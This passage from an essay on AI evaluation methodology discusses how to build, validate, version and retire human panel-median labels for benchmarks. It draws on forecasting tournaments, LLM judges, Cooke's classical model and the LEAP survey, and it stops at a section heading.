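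| Panel size | Average distance of the panel median from another rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 1.72 |
| 25 | 1.64 |
| Whole population | 1.60 |

A system with an average distance of 1.81 performs about as well as a panel of five raters. This estimate becomes imprecise for good systems, because going from nine raters to 25 reduces the average distance by only 0.08 points.

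Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three older datasets. A classifier that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.24 raters before they corrected its probabilities and 7.63 after. A classifier that predicted whether people would find news credible was worth 0.48 raters, so asking one person about every other story would have been slightly more informative. Reddit's vote totals did about as well as 2.39 raters at predicting which of two pictures people preferred, even though most pictures had hundreds or thousands of votes.

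The result depends on how the evaluator combines the human answers, and a poor method can make a machine look much better. When Resnick and colleagues used the raw share of votes as the human panel's probability, Reddit's equivalence rose from 2.39 to 11.41. After one vote, the raw share is 0% or 100%, and their scoring rule heavily penalises confident mistakes.

They also argue that when the label is a matter of opinion, evaluators should score a system against one rater at a time and average the scores. Suppose 95% of raters agree on each of four yes-or-no items and 55% agree on each of six others. System A gives the majority answer on the first four and the minority answer on the rest, while system B does the reverse. A scores 40% against the majority vote and B scores 60%. But A agrees with a randomly chosen rater 65% of the time and B only 35%, because B gives the minority answer on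 the items where nearly all raters agree.

On a rating scale, the equivalent score is the average absolute difference between the system's rating and each rater's, as in the earlier example of the evenly divided panel of 101.

### Systems that copy the panel

A system can do well against a panel by repeating what the panel said. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, forecasters can see a market price for each market question, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, raised this figure in July 2026, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, discusses it. A model that adjusts the price slightly would be expected to produce such a high correlation, but the correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4.5 did this, since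 two well-informed forecasters will also tend to agree.

Copying the market price helps a system's score most when the organisers score unresolved questions against the crowd, as the original 2024 design did. Suppose the price in the prompt is 40% and has moved to 42% when the organisers compute the scores. A system that copies the price gets a squared error of (0.40 − 0.42)², or 0.0004, which is almost perfect. A system that has found good evidence for 70% gets 0.0784.

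The current market scores appear to use only resolved questions. Dominus recalculated the superforecasters' score from their 57 resolved market questions alone and got 75.58, compared with a published 75.6. The organisers now take a forecaster's squared error on each question and subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. They then average these differences and convert the average, D, into an index:

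index = 100 × (1 − √(D + C)).

C is the market's average squared error, which was about 0.077 in August 2026. Dominus calculates that a system that submits the price it was shown scores 70.93. A system that always answers 50% would score 50.

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. They typically score 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, so most of their gain over 50 comes from the price, and they would score higher if they copied it exactly. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 score no higher than an entry that just copies the price. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, beat that score by 4.67 points, and Cassi, the best-known AI entry, beats it by 5.67.

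Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts did significantly worse than the price they were shown. But the test uses the price on the due date, which was more accurate and which nobody had seen, so it sets a harder standard than copying the price shown.

Dominus recommends publishing the copier's score, which would be useful for any benchmark that puts a strong reference answer in the prompt. When the label is a panel median, it is better to leave the label out of the prompt. A system may still have seen the panel's published answers in training or through web search, so the evaluator should keep some labels private.

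### When the system is better than the panel

A proxy label can be wrong, and a system that is right will then lose points. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 unrelated events a 20% chance of happening within ten years, but the true chance is 10%. Three systems give the same answer to every question:

| System's answer | Distance from the panel | Average squared error if 10 events happen |
|---|---|---|
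| 10% | 10 points | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0 points | 0.10 |
| 30% | 10 points | 0.13 |

Three systems answer 10%, 20% and 30% to a question on which the panel's median is 20%. Scored against the median, the 20% system is perfect and the other two tie. Ten years later, the 10% system turns out to be the most accurate and the 30% system the least accurate.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Let a be the system's error on an item and b the panel's error, so that the distance between them is a − b. Averaged over items,

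(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

The b² term is the same for every system. If every system's errors are unrelated to the panel's, the last term averages to zero and the systems are ranked correctly. If a system tends to make the same mistakes as the panel, the last term improves its score. A system that copies the panel's answers, so that a equals b, always gets a perfect score.

In an example from Resnick and colleagues with yes-or-no labels, a panel is right on 90% of items, so a perfect system scores 90% against it. A system that is right on only 80% of items can also score 90%, by repeating all of the panel's mistakes and making an equal number of its own. To correct the scores, an evaluator would need to know how the two sets of errors are related, which they can't learn without the true answers.

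They also prove that when the truth is objective but hidden, no panel size guarantees the right score or even the right order of two systems. They consider this situation uncommon, because facts can usually be checked eventually. Forecasts for 2100 are an exception. If a system's forecasts for 2100 are close to the panel's, that is evidence that it agrees with skilled forecasters, but a large distance isn't evidence that it forecasts badly. The evaluator should save the forecasts and the system's reasons so that people can examine the biggest disagreements.

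### Fitting an LLM judge to panel labels

Some benchmarks ask for a written answer instead of a number, and a panel can't read every answer from every new system. Evaluators can use the panel to fit an LLM judge:

1. The panel rates a few hundred answers written by several systems.
2. The evaluator divides them into a development set and a test set, keeping all answers to the same question together.
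3. Using only the development set, the evaluator adjusts the judge's instructions and examples until its ratings are close to the panel medians.
4. The evaluator measures the judge once on the test set, against both the panel medians and the noise floor.

The third step can include a numerical correction. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every LLM judge gave lower average ratings than the human raters on six of seven sets of graded items. If a judge is 0.8 points too low on average, adding 0.8 to its ratings removes that gap, but it doesn't help the judge tell good answers from bad ones. The judge also needs to be checked again when the systems improve or start writing in a different style.

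The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, is a way to decide whether a judge can replace human raters. The evaluator sets aside one rater at a time and checks, on each item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both. The judge wins against the rater if

judge's share of items > rater's share − ε,

by a margin too large to be chance. It passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost, and the suggested values are 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The test needs at least three raters and roughly 50 to 100 items.

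The allowance lets a judge pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. If an expert is at least as close as the judge on 75% of items, the judge needs to be at least as close as the expert on only a little over 55%. The test also compares the judge with individuals, so passing doesn't mean the judge is as good as a panel median.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether disagreement among judges can reveal unclear instructions, and whether rewriting those instructions improves the judges. They used five language-model judges from three companies. They split each scoring guide into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had another language model rewrite them. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses. Neither the selection nor the rewriting used human ratings.

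On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with one another from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The control rewrites had little effect on this agreement. But the judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change (the rank correlation moved by −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

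According to Han and Kim, the rewriting model picks one reading of an ambiguous clause without knowing which one the human raters had in mind. The judges then agree on that reading, which may be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses and a small set of human ratings to decide what those clauses should mean. Three of the five judges and the rewriting model were versions of Claude, so a more varied group might give different results.

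They also found a simpler problem. One medical criterion was met only if the response did *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked them and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Positively worded criteria avoid this error.

### Language models as panel members

If a language model can grade answers, an evaluator may want to replace the human panel with several models. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a small trial in which six language models served as the expert panel for a script concordance test taken by 25 medical students. ChatGPT had written the questions.

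Models used this way tend to agree with themselves too much. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had agreed on 141 of 180 questions (78.3%). The researchers gave each model the questions five times, and every model agreed with itself more often than the experts had agreed with one another. In its least random setting, Llama 3 counted as reaching agreement on all 180 questions, so an evaluator relying on its answers would not have known that the experts had failed to agree on 39 of the questions.

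*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of variety when models answered surveys for cybersecurity staff. The models' answers were consistent but differed systematically from the experts' and stayed closer to the middle of the scale. One part of the study had only six human experts, and the models were older. The paper concluded that models are useful for trying out a survey but not for replacing the people who answer it.

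Adding models to a human panel causes a similar problem. If an evaluator adds five runs of one model to the eleven slant raters, and each run gives a 6, the label moves from 5 to 6. The median counts the five runs as independent opinions, even though they all come from the same model.

Using language models to make the answer key is riskier when the key will score other language models, because models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a fast automatic grader. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. With a key made by such models, a system that shares their mistakes would get full marks for them. It is safer to take the labels from people and use models to find confusing questions before the panel sees them.

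## Validating the labels

Evaluators need to test human labels for both reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely the same panel or a new one would reproduce the label on another attempt. Validity is how well the label measures what its users say it measures. The two need separate tests because a panel can give the same wrong median every month.

### Four tests of reliability

The cheapest test needs no new data. The evaluator splits each item's raters at random into two halves and compares the medians. Suppose 22 people have rated six texts for slant:

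| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of one half | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Median of the other half | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The gaps are 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares average 1, so the typical gap is 1 point. Half of that, 0.5, estimates the full panel's standard error. Halving the number of raters doubles the variance of the median, and taking the difference between two such medians doubles it again. The gap therefore has four times the variance of the full panel's median, or twice its standard error. For 22 raters with a spread of 2, the formula for roughly normal ratings gives almost the same answer, 0.53. A single split depends on luck, so the evaluator should average over a hundred or more random splits and use every item in the benchmark.

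If the medians of the same two halves correlate at 0.64 across items, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full panel's reliability as 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64), or 0.78. Labels from another panel of the same size should correlate with these at roughly 0.78.

Both halves of a split panel come from the same recruitment, so only a second panel can test whether people recruited differently would give similar labels. Suppose two panels of 25 people, recruited through different websites, rate 100 texts. If the ratings of each text have a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone should produce a typical gap of 0.71 points between the panels' medians. If the typical observed gap is 0.9, then √(0.9² − 0.71²), or about 0.55 points, comes from differences between the panels. Dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation among panels, about 0.4 points. The evaluator should also check whether one panel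 usually rates higher, because larger panels won't remove a consistent shift.

Asking the same raters again shows how much their answers vary over time. If a typical rater's answer changes by 1.4 points over two weeks, each answer contains about 1.4 / √2, or 1 point, of momentary noise. If the standard deviation among raters is 2 points, that noise accounts for a quarter of the variance.

When a panel answers the same question again after a longer gap, changes in its answers reflect both noise and real changes of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers to a question its LEAP survey asked twice, nine months apart. Panelists gave the probability that AI in 2040 would reach each level of a ten-point scale of technological impact, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and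 superforecasters who answered both times, the expected level changed by no more than one point for 74%, rose by more for 15% and fell by more for 11%. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the average rose by only 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

Even so, the level that the largest share of superforecasters rated most likely rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". A label based on the most popular level would have moved up one level. The two surveys were nine months apart, so AI news may have caused some of the change, and nobody can say how much was noise. Asking a random tenth of the panel again after two weeks would help to separate noise from real changes of opinion.

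The fourth test changes the wording, as in the split-ballot experiments described earlier, and uses the same subtraction as the second-panel test. With 100 raters on each of two wordings, chance typically produces a gap of 0.35 points. If the observed gap is 0.6, about 0.48 is due to the wording, which corresponds to a spread of 0.34 among wordings.

### Agreement between people who share an error

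All four tests compare one set of human answers with another, so an error common to both sets drops out. If that error is b, each half's median is too high by b, and subtracting one median from the other removes it completely. The table shows what happens as the panel grows when b is 1 point and the spread is 2:

| Raters | Average gap between the two halves | Typical distance of the label from the truth |
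|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

If 10,000 raters are split into two halves, the halves can agree almost perfectly on a label that is a full point off. Using a second panel, repeating the question or rewording it also won't reveal the error if the error affects both sets of answers equally.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used language models as the panel. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and asked four chatbots to respond. Four LLM judges, each from a different company, decided whether each response showed appropriate uncertainty about the missing details. Two independent clinicians also rated a sample of 50 responses. The judges approved between 66% and 84% of that sample, while the stricter clinician approved 52%.

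Even perfect agreement among the judges would not have revealed that gap. But the human reference needed validating too. The other clinician approved 70%, more than the strictest judge, so it is unclear how lenient the judges were. The deletions also didn't always work as intended. By Afrasyab's own count, 14 of the 33 different prompts behind the sample were still answerable, and a confident reply to those may have been fine.

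### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

To measure a shared error in a proxy label, the evaluator needs seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, but the panel doesn't. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, uses seed questions to decide how much weight to give each expert.

For each seed, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let p be these expected shares and s the shares observed over N seeds. The mismatch is

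I = Σ s ln(s / p).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The evaluator finds it by comparing 2N × I to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score near 0 means chance is a poor explanation for the expert's misses.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 seeds. The true answers fall into Ana's bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so her calibration score is 1. Ben's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight true answers fell outside his ranges when only two were expected to. His mismatch is 0.311, so 2N × I is 12.4 and his calibration score is about 0.006.

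The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The score for one question is Σ p ln(p / r), where r is the share of the plausible range that each bin covers, and the evaluator averages it over questions. On a question with a plausible range of 0 to 100, Ana typically answers 20, 50 and 80, which scores 0.23. Ben answers 40, 50 and 60, which scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so Ana gets 0.23 and Ben about 0.007. After rescaling, Ben has 3% of the total weight, although his ranges are five times as informative as Ana's. The method combines the experts' distributions using these weights, and usually gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

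The best-known evidence for the method comes from 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. When the comparison also included putting all the weight on the single best expert, Cooke's weights came first in 27.

That paper also explains why the 44 wins overstate the advantage of performance weights. The comparison measured success as calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights, and it used the same seeds that had determined them. A fair test sets the weights on some seeds and scores them on others. Colson and Cooke did this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), and performance weights still won in 26 of 33 studies. Performance weights had the advantage because they gave narrower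 ranges, though equal weights were better calibrated.

Critics also object to using the calibration score as a weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) summarises two earlier complaints: the score is not a proper scoring rule (under which experts do best by reporting their true beliefs), and the weights depend heavily on which seeds the organisers choose. The score is a p-value, which varies widely by chance even among perfectly calibrated experts. If two such experts had equally narrow ranges and independent results, one would get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time.

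The 2026 paper also describes a problem with related seeds. If ten seeds all depend on how fast AI improves, one surprise about AI pushes most of the answers into the same bins for every expert. The ten seeds then provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones, but the usual formula treats them as independent.

More seeds make the weights steadier but take up more of the experts' time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion by the decision analyst Robert Clemen that Cooke's method probably needs more than ten seeds. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) varied the number of seeds for a panel of different language models answering exam questions. With five seeds per subject, Cooke's weights gave 85.85% accuracy, compared with 86.52% for a method the paper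 calls global weighting. With fifty, Cooke's weights gave 87.42% and global weighting gave 86.78%.

To keep the median, an evaluator can sort the answers and add up their weights from the lowest answer upward. The weighted median is the answer at which the running total passes half of the total weight. With ten seeds or fewer, equal weights are safer.

Even without weighting, seeds show how far the panel's median tends to miss. If the medians on 25 unrelated seeds are 8 percentage points too low on average, and the misses have a standard deviation of 15, the shared error is about 8 points with a standard error of 3. The evaluator could then add 8 points to similar labels. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes expert medians next to versions corrected for the experts' past pessimism, so readers can see how much the correction matters. A correction works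 only if the panel makes the same kind of mistake on the contested questions, and the 2022 tournament shows that the direction of the error can depend on the subject.

### What happened to the 2022 forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts with the outcomes. The table below shows some of these comparisons. The first two rows give the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the last two give median forecasts of a quantity.

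| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% | The score that got these probabilities |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

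Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts were closer on AI, and the superforecasters on these two climate questions. An evaluator who averaged the errors over both subjects could find little overall bias and wrongly conclude that the labels needed no correction.

The Olympiad result was a large miss, but about one in 43 of a well-calibrated panel's 2.3% forecasts should come true. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Faster general progress in AI would have improved all four results, so they are closer to one surprise counted several times than to four independent failures, which is the same problem as with related seeds.

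Across all 38 questions, the groups' accuracy differed by at most 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Taking the median helped more than choosing one group over another. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, which is good evidence for using a panel's median instead of one expert's answer.

Individual participants did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Any evaluator building proxy labels should still compute both rules on the seeds. If the trend rule is as accurate as the panel, it is a much cheaper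 source of labels.

### How LEAP's forecasts for 2026 are turning out

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Some of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low.

In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 figure years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more.

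A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three in total. Five successes in 15 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so the score is noisy. The question was about the published score, though, and the 2026 forecast of it was too low.

Another LEAP question was about the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR. Length is the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast,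 and more than seven months remained in which a model could exceed the other two.

These early results may make the panel look more biased than it is. Both questions are about the best result so far, which can only rise, so a forecast can prove too low by May but can't prove too high until the year ends. A fair assessment of LEAP's 2026 medians requires the results of all the questions, including those on hiring and data centres.

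Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another panel whose record for 2025 is complete. The panel had 421 people, many of them early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
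| Cybench, security tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This panel was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on another. Its largest errors were on questions other than the benchmarks. An evaluator who had used benchmarks as seed questions would have trusted the panel's revenue forecast too much.

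Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so his ranking is weaker evidence than results from a set of questions fixed in advance, but the error is in the same direction as in the tournament.

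### From next year to 2100

Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions could support their median forecast on long-term ones, either by showing which forecasters to believe or by showing that the whole panel understands the subject.

The tournament doesn't help an evaluator choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% as the label for extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, an evaluator would have had a reason to lower the label, but their estimates tended to be neither higher nor lower than other participants'.

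Evidence about whole panels covers much shorter periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period about 95 times as long as 300 days.

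A larger study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, the collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A group's forecasts can therefore be well calibrated on average even if its members share a large error on the subject an evaluator cares about.

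Probability estimates for very rare events are also hard to check against outcomes. To get evidence that favoured one of the two extinction estimates by 20 to 1, an evaluator would need the outcomes of about 80 independent events of the same kind if the true probability were 3%, and about 160 if it were 0.38%. For extinction, there is at most one such event.

Short-term questions are better at ruling out long-term labels than at confirming them. If a score reaches the panel's 2030 figure before the end of 2026, both the 2026 and 2030 labels are wrong. An evaluator can ask the panel about the same quantity one, three and ten years ahead. If the one-year median turns out to be far off, the ten-year question needs a new survey. A close one-year median shows only that the panel forecasts well one year ahead, so the evaluator should still widen the interval around later medians at least as fast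 as errors grow with the horizon on resolved questions.

### Testing an opinion label

Some tests can provide evidence against an opinion label, even though no outcome will show that it was wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to know how clear its patients find a chatbot's explanations. A panel of 100 people rates each explanation from 1 to 9.

The panel's median can differ from the patients' if the two groups differ in age. Suppose 55% of patients are over 60, but only 40% of a 100-person panel are. If the older raters give an explanation a 4 and the younger ones give it a 6, the panel's median is 6, while the patients' would be 4. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each older rater by 55/40, or 1.375, and each younger one by 45/60, or 0.75, which gives a weighted median of 4. Unequal weights reduce precision, so the 100 raters give about as much precision as 91 equally weighted ones.

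Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the evaluator has measured. Older people who join online panels, for example, may be more comfortable with technical writing than other patients their age. The evaluator can check for such differences by asking the panel a question whose answer the hospital already knows for all its patients, such as whether they book appointments online. If the weighted panel's figure is very different from the hospital's, the panel probably differs from the patients in other ways too.

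**Do information and discussion change the ratings?** The evaluator has two randomly assigned groups rate the same texts twice. Between the ratings, one group receives an explanation of the medical terms or discusses the texts, and the other does nothing. Suppose the average of the medians rises from 5.0 to 6.0 in the informed group and from 5.0 to 5.2 in the control group. The information then accounts for 0.8 points. The first label can still be right, because patients may read the chatbot's answer without help, but it measures a first impression and the evaluator should name it accordingly.

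**Do known groups differ as expected?** Before collecting ratings, the evaluator writes down the differences that valid labels should show. For example, nurses should rate the explanations clearer than patients do, and everyone should rate a professionally simplified text clearer than the original. If the simplified texts get no higher ratings, the panel is probably not rating clarity. Writing these predictions down first matters because almost any difference is easy to explain afterwards. In LEAP's 2026 survey, for instance, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Someone who expected the experts to agree with the superforecasters, as they did on problem-solving, would have been wrong.

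Known groups can test the scoring rule as well as the label. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how far apart countries were in their answers to the World Values Survey before comparing language models with them. On one measure, the average squared difference between answers, the United States and the United Kingdom were 0.009 apart and Germany and Iran were 0.069 apart, the order most people would expect. These distances make a model's score easier to interpret. One version of Mistral was 0.022 from American answers, within the range of differences among Western countries.

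A system can match the panel median on every question and still combine opinions that few people hold together. Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions went together in the same pattern as people's do. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart on this measure, but the same Mistral setup was 1.62 from the American pattern. Llama 3 was closer to that pattern, at 1.29, even though it was further than Mistral from the average American answers. The models were small and are now old, but the check is easy to repeat.

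**Do other measures agree?** Patients who find an explanation clear should usually be able to answer questions about it. Suppose the clarity labels correlate at 0.60 with scores on a short quiz. Noise in both measures lowers that figure. If the labels have a reliability of 0.78 and the quiz scores 0.70, the corrected correlation is

0.60 / √(0.78 × 0.70) = 0.81.

That strongly supports the label. People other than the raters should take the quiz, because someone who has just failed it may rate the text as unclear for that reason. The labels should also correlate only weakly with things other than clarity, such as whether the reader liked the advice. If they correlate more strongly with liking than with quiz scores, the evaluator has probably measured liking.

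### When labels age

A proxy label can become outdated long before its question resolves. In June 2026, an AI system with access to METR's May result might have predicted 6 hours for the end of the year. The experts' median in the spring survey was 3.4 hours, so that prediction would have counted as 2.6 hours off, while a system without that result that answered 3.4 would have had a perfect score. A fair comparison gives both systems only information from before the panel answered, or uses a new panel.

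The standard a label represents can also become outdated. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the benchmark's superforecaster baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems now answer different questions. The organisers adjust for question difficulty, which adds uncertainty. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one may beat the human score by luck.

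The median LEAP forecasts for when AI would beat that baseline were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one AI system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, as did 17 entries on a preliminary leaderboard for data questions. The objections to the baseline make this weaker evidence about AI than the title suggests, but all three medians look too late.

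*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a separate tournament that used a current human team. Ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams was 20 points.

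A panel median becomes much less useful as a proxy label when the system is as accurate as the panel. If their errors are equally large and unrelated, the panel's own error makes up half of the average squared distance between them. It is then better to wait for actual outcomes when possible.

Opinion labels age differently, because a median from October 2026 remains a correct record of that month's opinion but may stop describing the public within a year. For either kind of label, the evaluator should publish an expiry date with the label and list events that would end it sooner, such as a result beyond the panel's 95th percentile. The evaluator should give new medians a new version number and keep the old ones available, so that readers can tell whether a system improved or the answer key changed.

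### What to publish

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI evaluations, with five categories drawn from a review of 52 papers. Their tool collects existing documentation for 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields filled in. Some of the missing details may exist in papers that the automatic extraction misread. But Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation, so readers can rarely check a score against a second source.

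Their categories also suit a panel-median key:

| Category | What to record for a panel-median key |
|---|---|
| Design | Whether each label is a proxy or an opinion, whose judgment it represents, and how the evaluator recruited the panel |
| Before execution | Every wording, the rule for divided items, predictions about known groups, and pilot results |
| Execution | The date of each answer, the order of the questions, what the panel read or discussed, and payments |
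| Lifecycle | Version, expiry date, events that end the label early, and whether it is current |
| Reporting and publication | Every anonymised answer, the median and its interval, and the result of each test, including failures |

The proposal includes a field that records whether a benchmark is active, outdated or replaced, but benchmark makers fill it in voluntarily. The field should be compulsory for panel medians, and each label should have its own status because labels in the same answer key become outdated at different times.

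The exact wording matters most. Readers could find the vote-share mistake in the LEAP report because they could compare the claim with the question.

### Which failures should withdraw a label

If a failed test shows that the label is a noisier measure of the right thing, evaluators should widen the interval. They should withdraw the label if the test shows that it measures something else or is already known to be wrong.

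Adding the variances from other sources of error widens the interval. The panel of 22 had a standard error of 0.53, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.0 points. Including the spread of 0.4 among panels and 0.34 among wordings raises the combined error to √(0.53² + 0.4² + 0.34²), or 0.75, and the interval to about ±1.5. The momentary noise found by asking people again is already part of the spread among raters, so it doesn't need to be added.

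Seeds, known groups and comparisons with other measures test the panel and the question format as well as individual items. If one of these tests fails, the decision in the table applies to every label from the same panel and format.

| Test | Failed result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Split halves | The halves differ more than the published interval implies | Widen |
| Second panel, proxy label | The medians differ by more than chance | Widen to cover both |
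| Second panel, opinion label | The medians differ even after weighting to the same population | Withdraw until the evaluator knows which panel represents the population |
| New wording, understood the same way | The medians differ by more than chance | Widen to cover both |
| New wording, understood differently | The versions ask different questions | Withdraw the combined label and publish two items |
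| Seed questions | The panel misses in both directions by more than its interval | Widen to match the misses |
| Seed questions | The panel misses mostly in one direction | Widen, and publish a corrected median beside the original |
| Simple rules | Predicting no change or continuing the trend is clearly more accurate on similar questions | Withdraw as a proxy label |
| Outcomes | Events have already passed the label | Withdraw, and use the outcome once it is final |
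| Information or discussion | An opinion median moves well beyond the control group's | Keep, but name it a first impression |
| Known groups | A difference that any valid label should show is missing, in a test large enough to detect it | Withdraw |
| Other measures | The corrected correlation is close to zero, or the label follows something else more closely | Withdraw |
| Age | The expiry date has passed | Withdraw from current rankings and keep in the archive |

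## A worked case: political slant in chatbot answers

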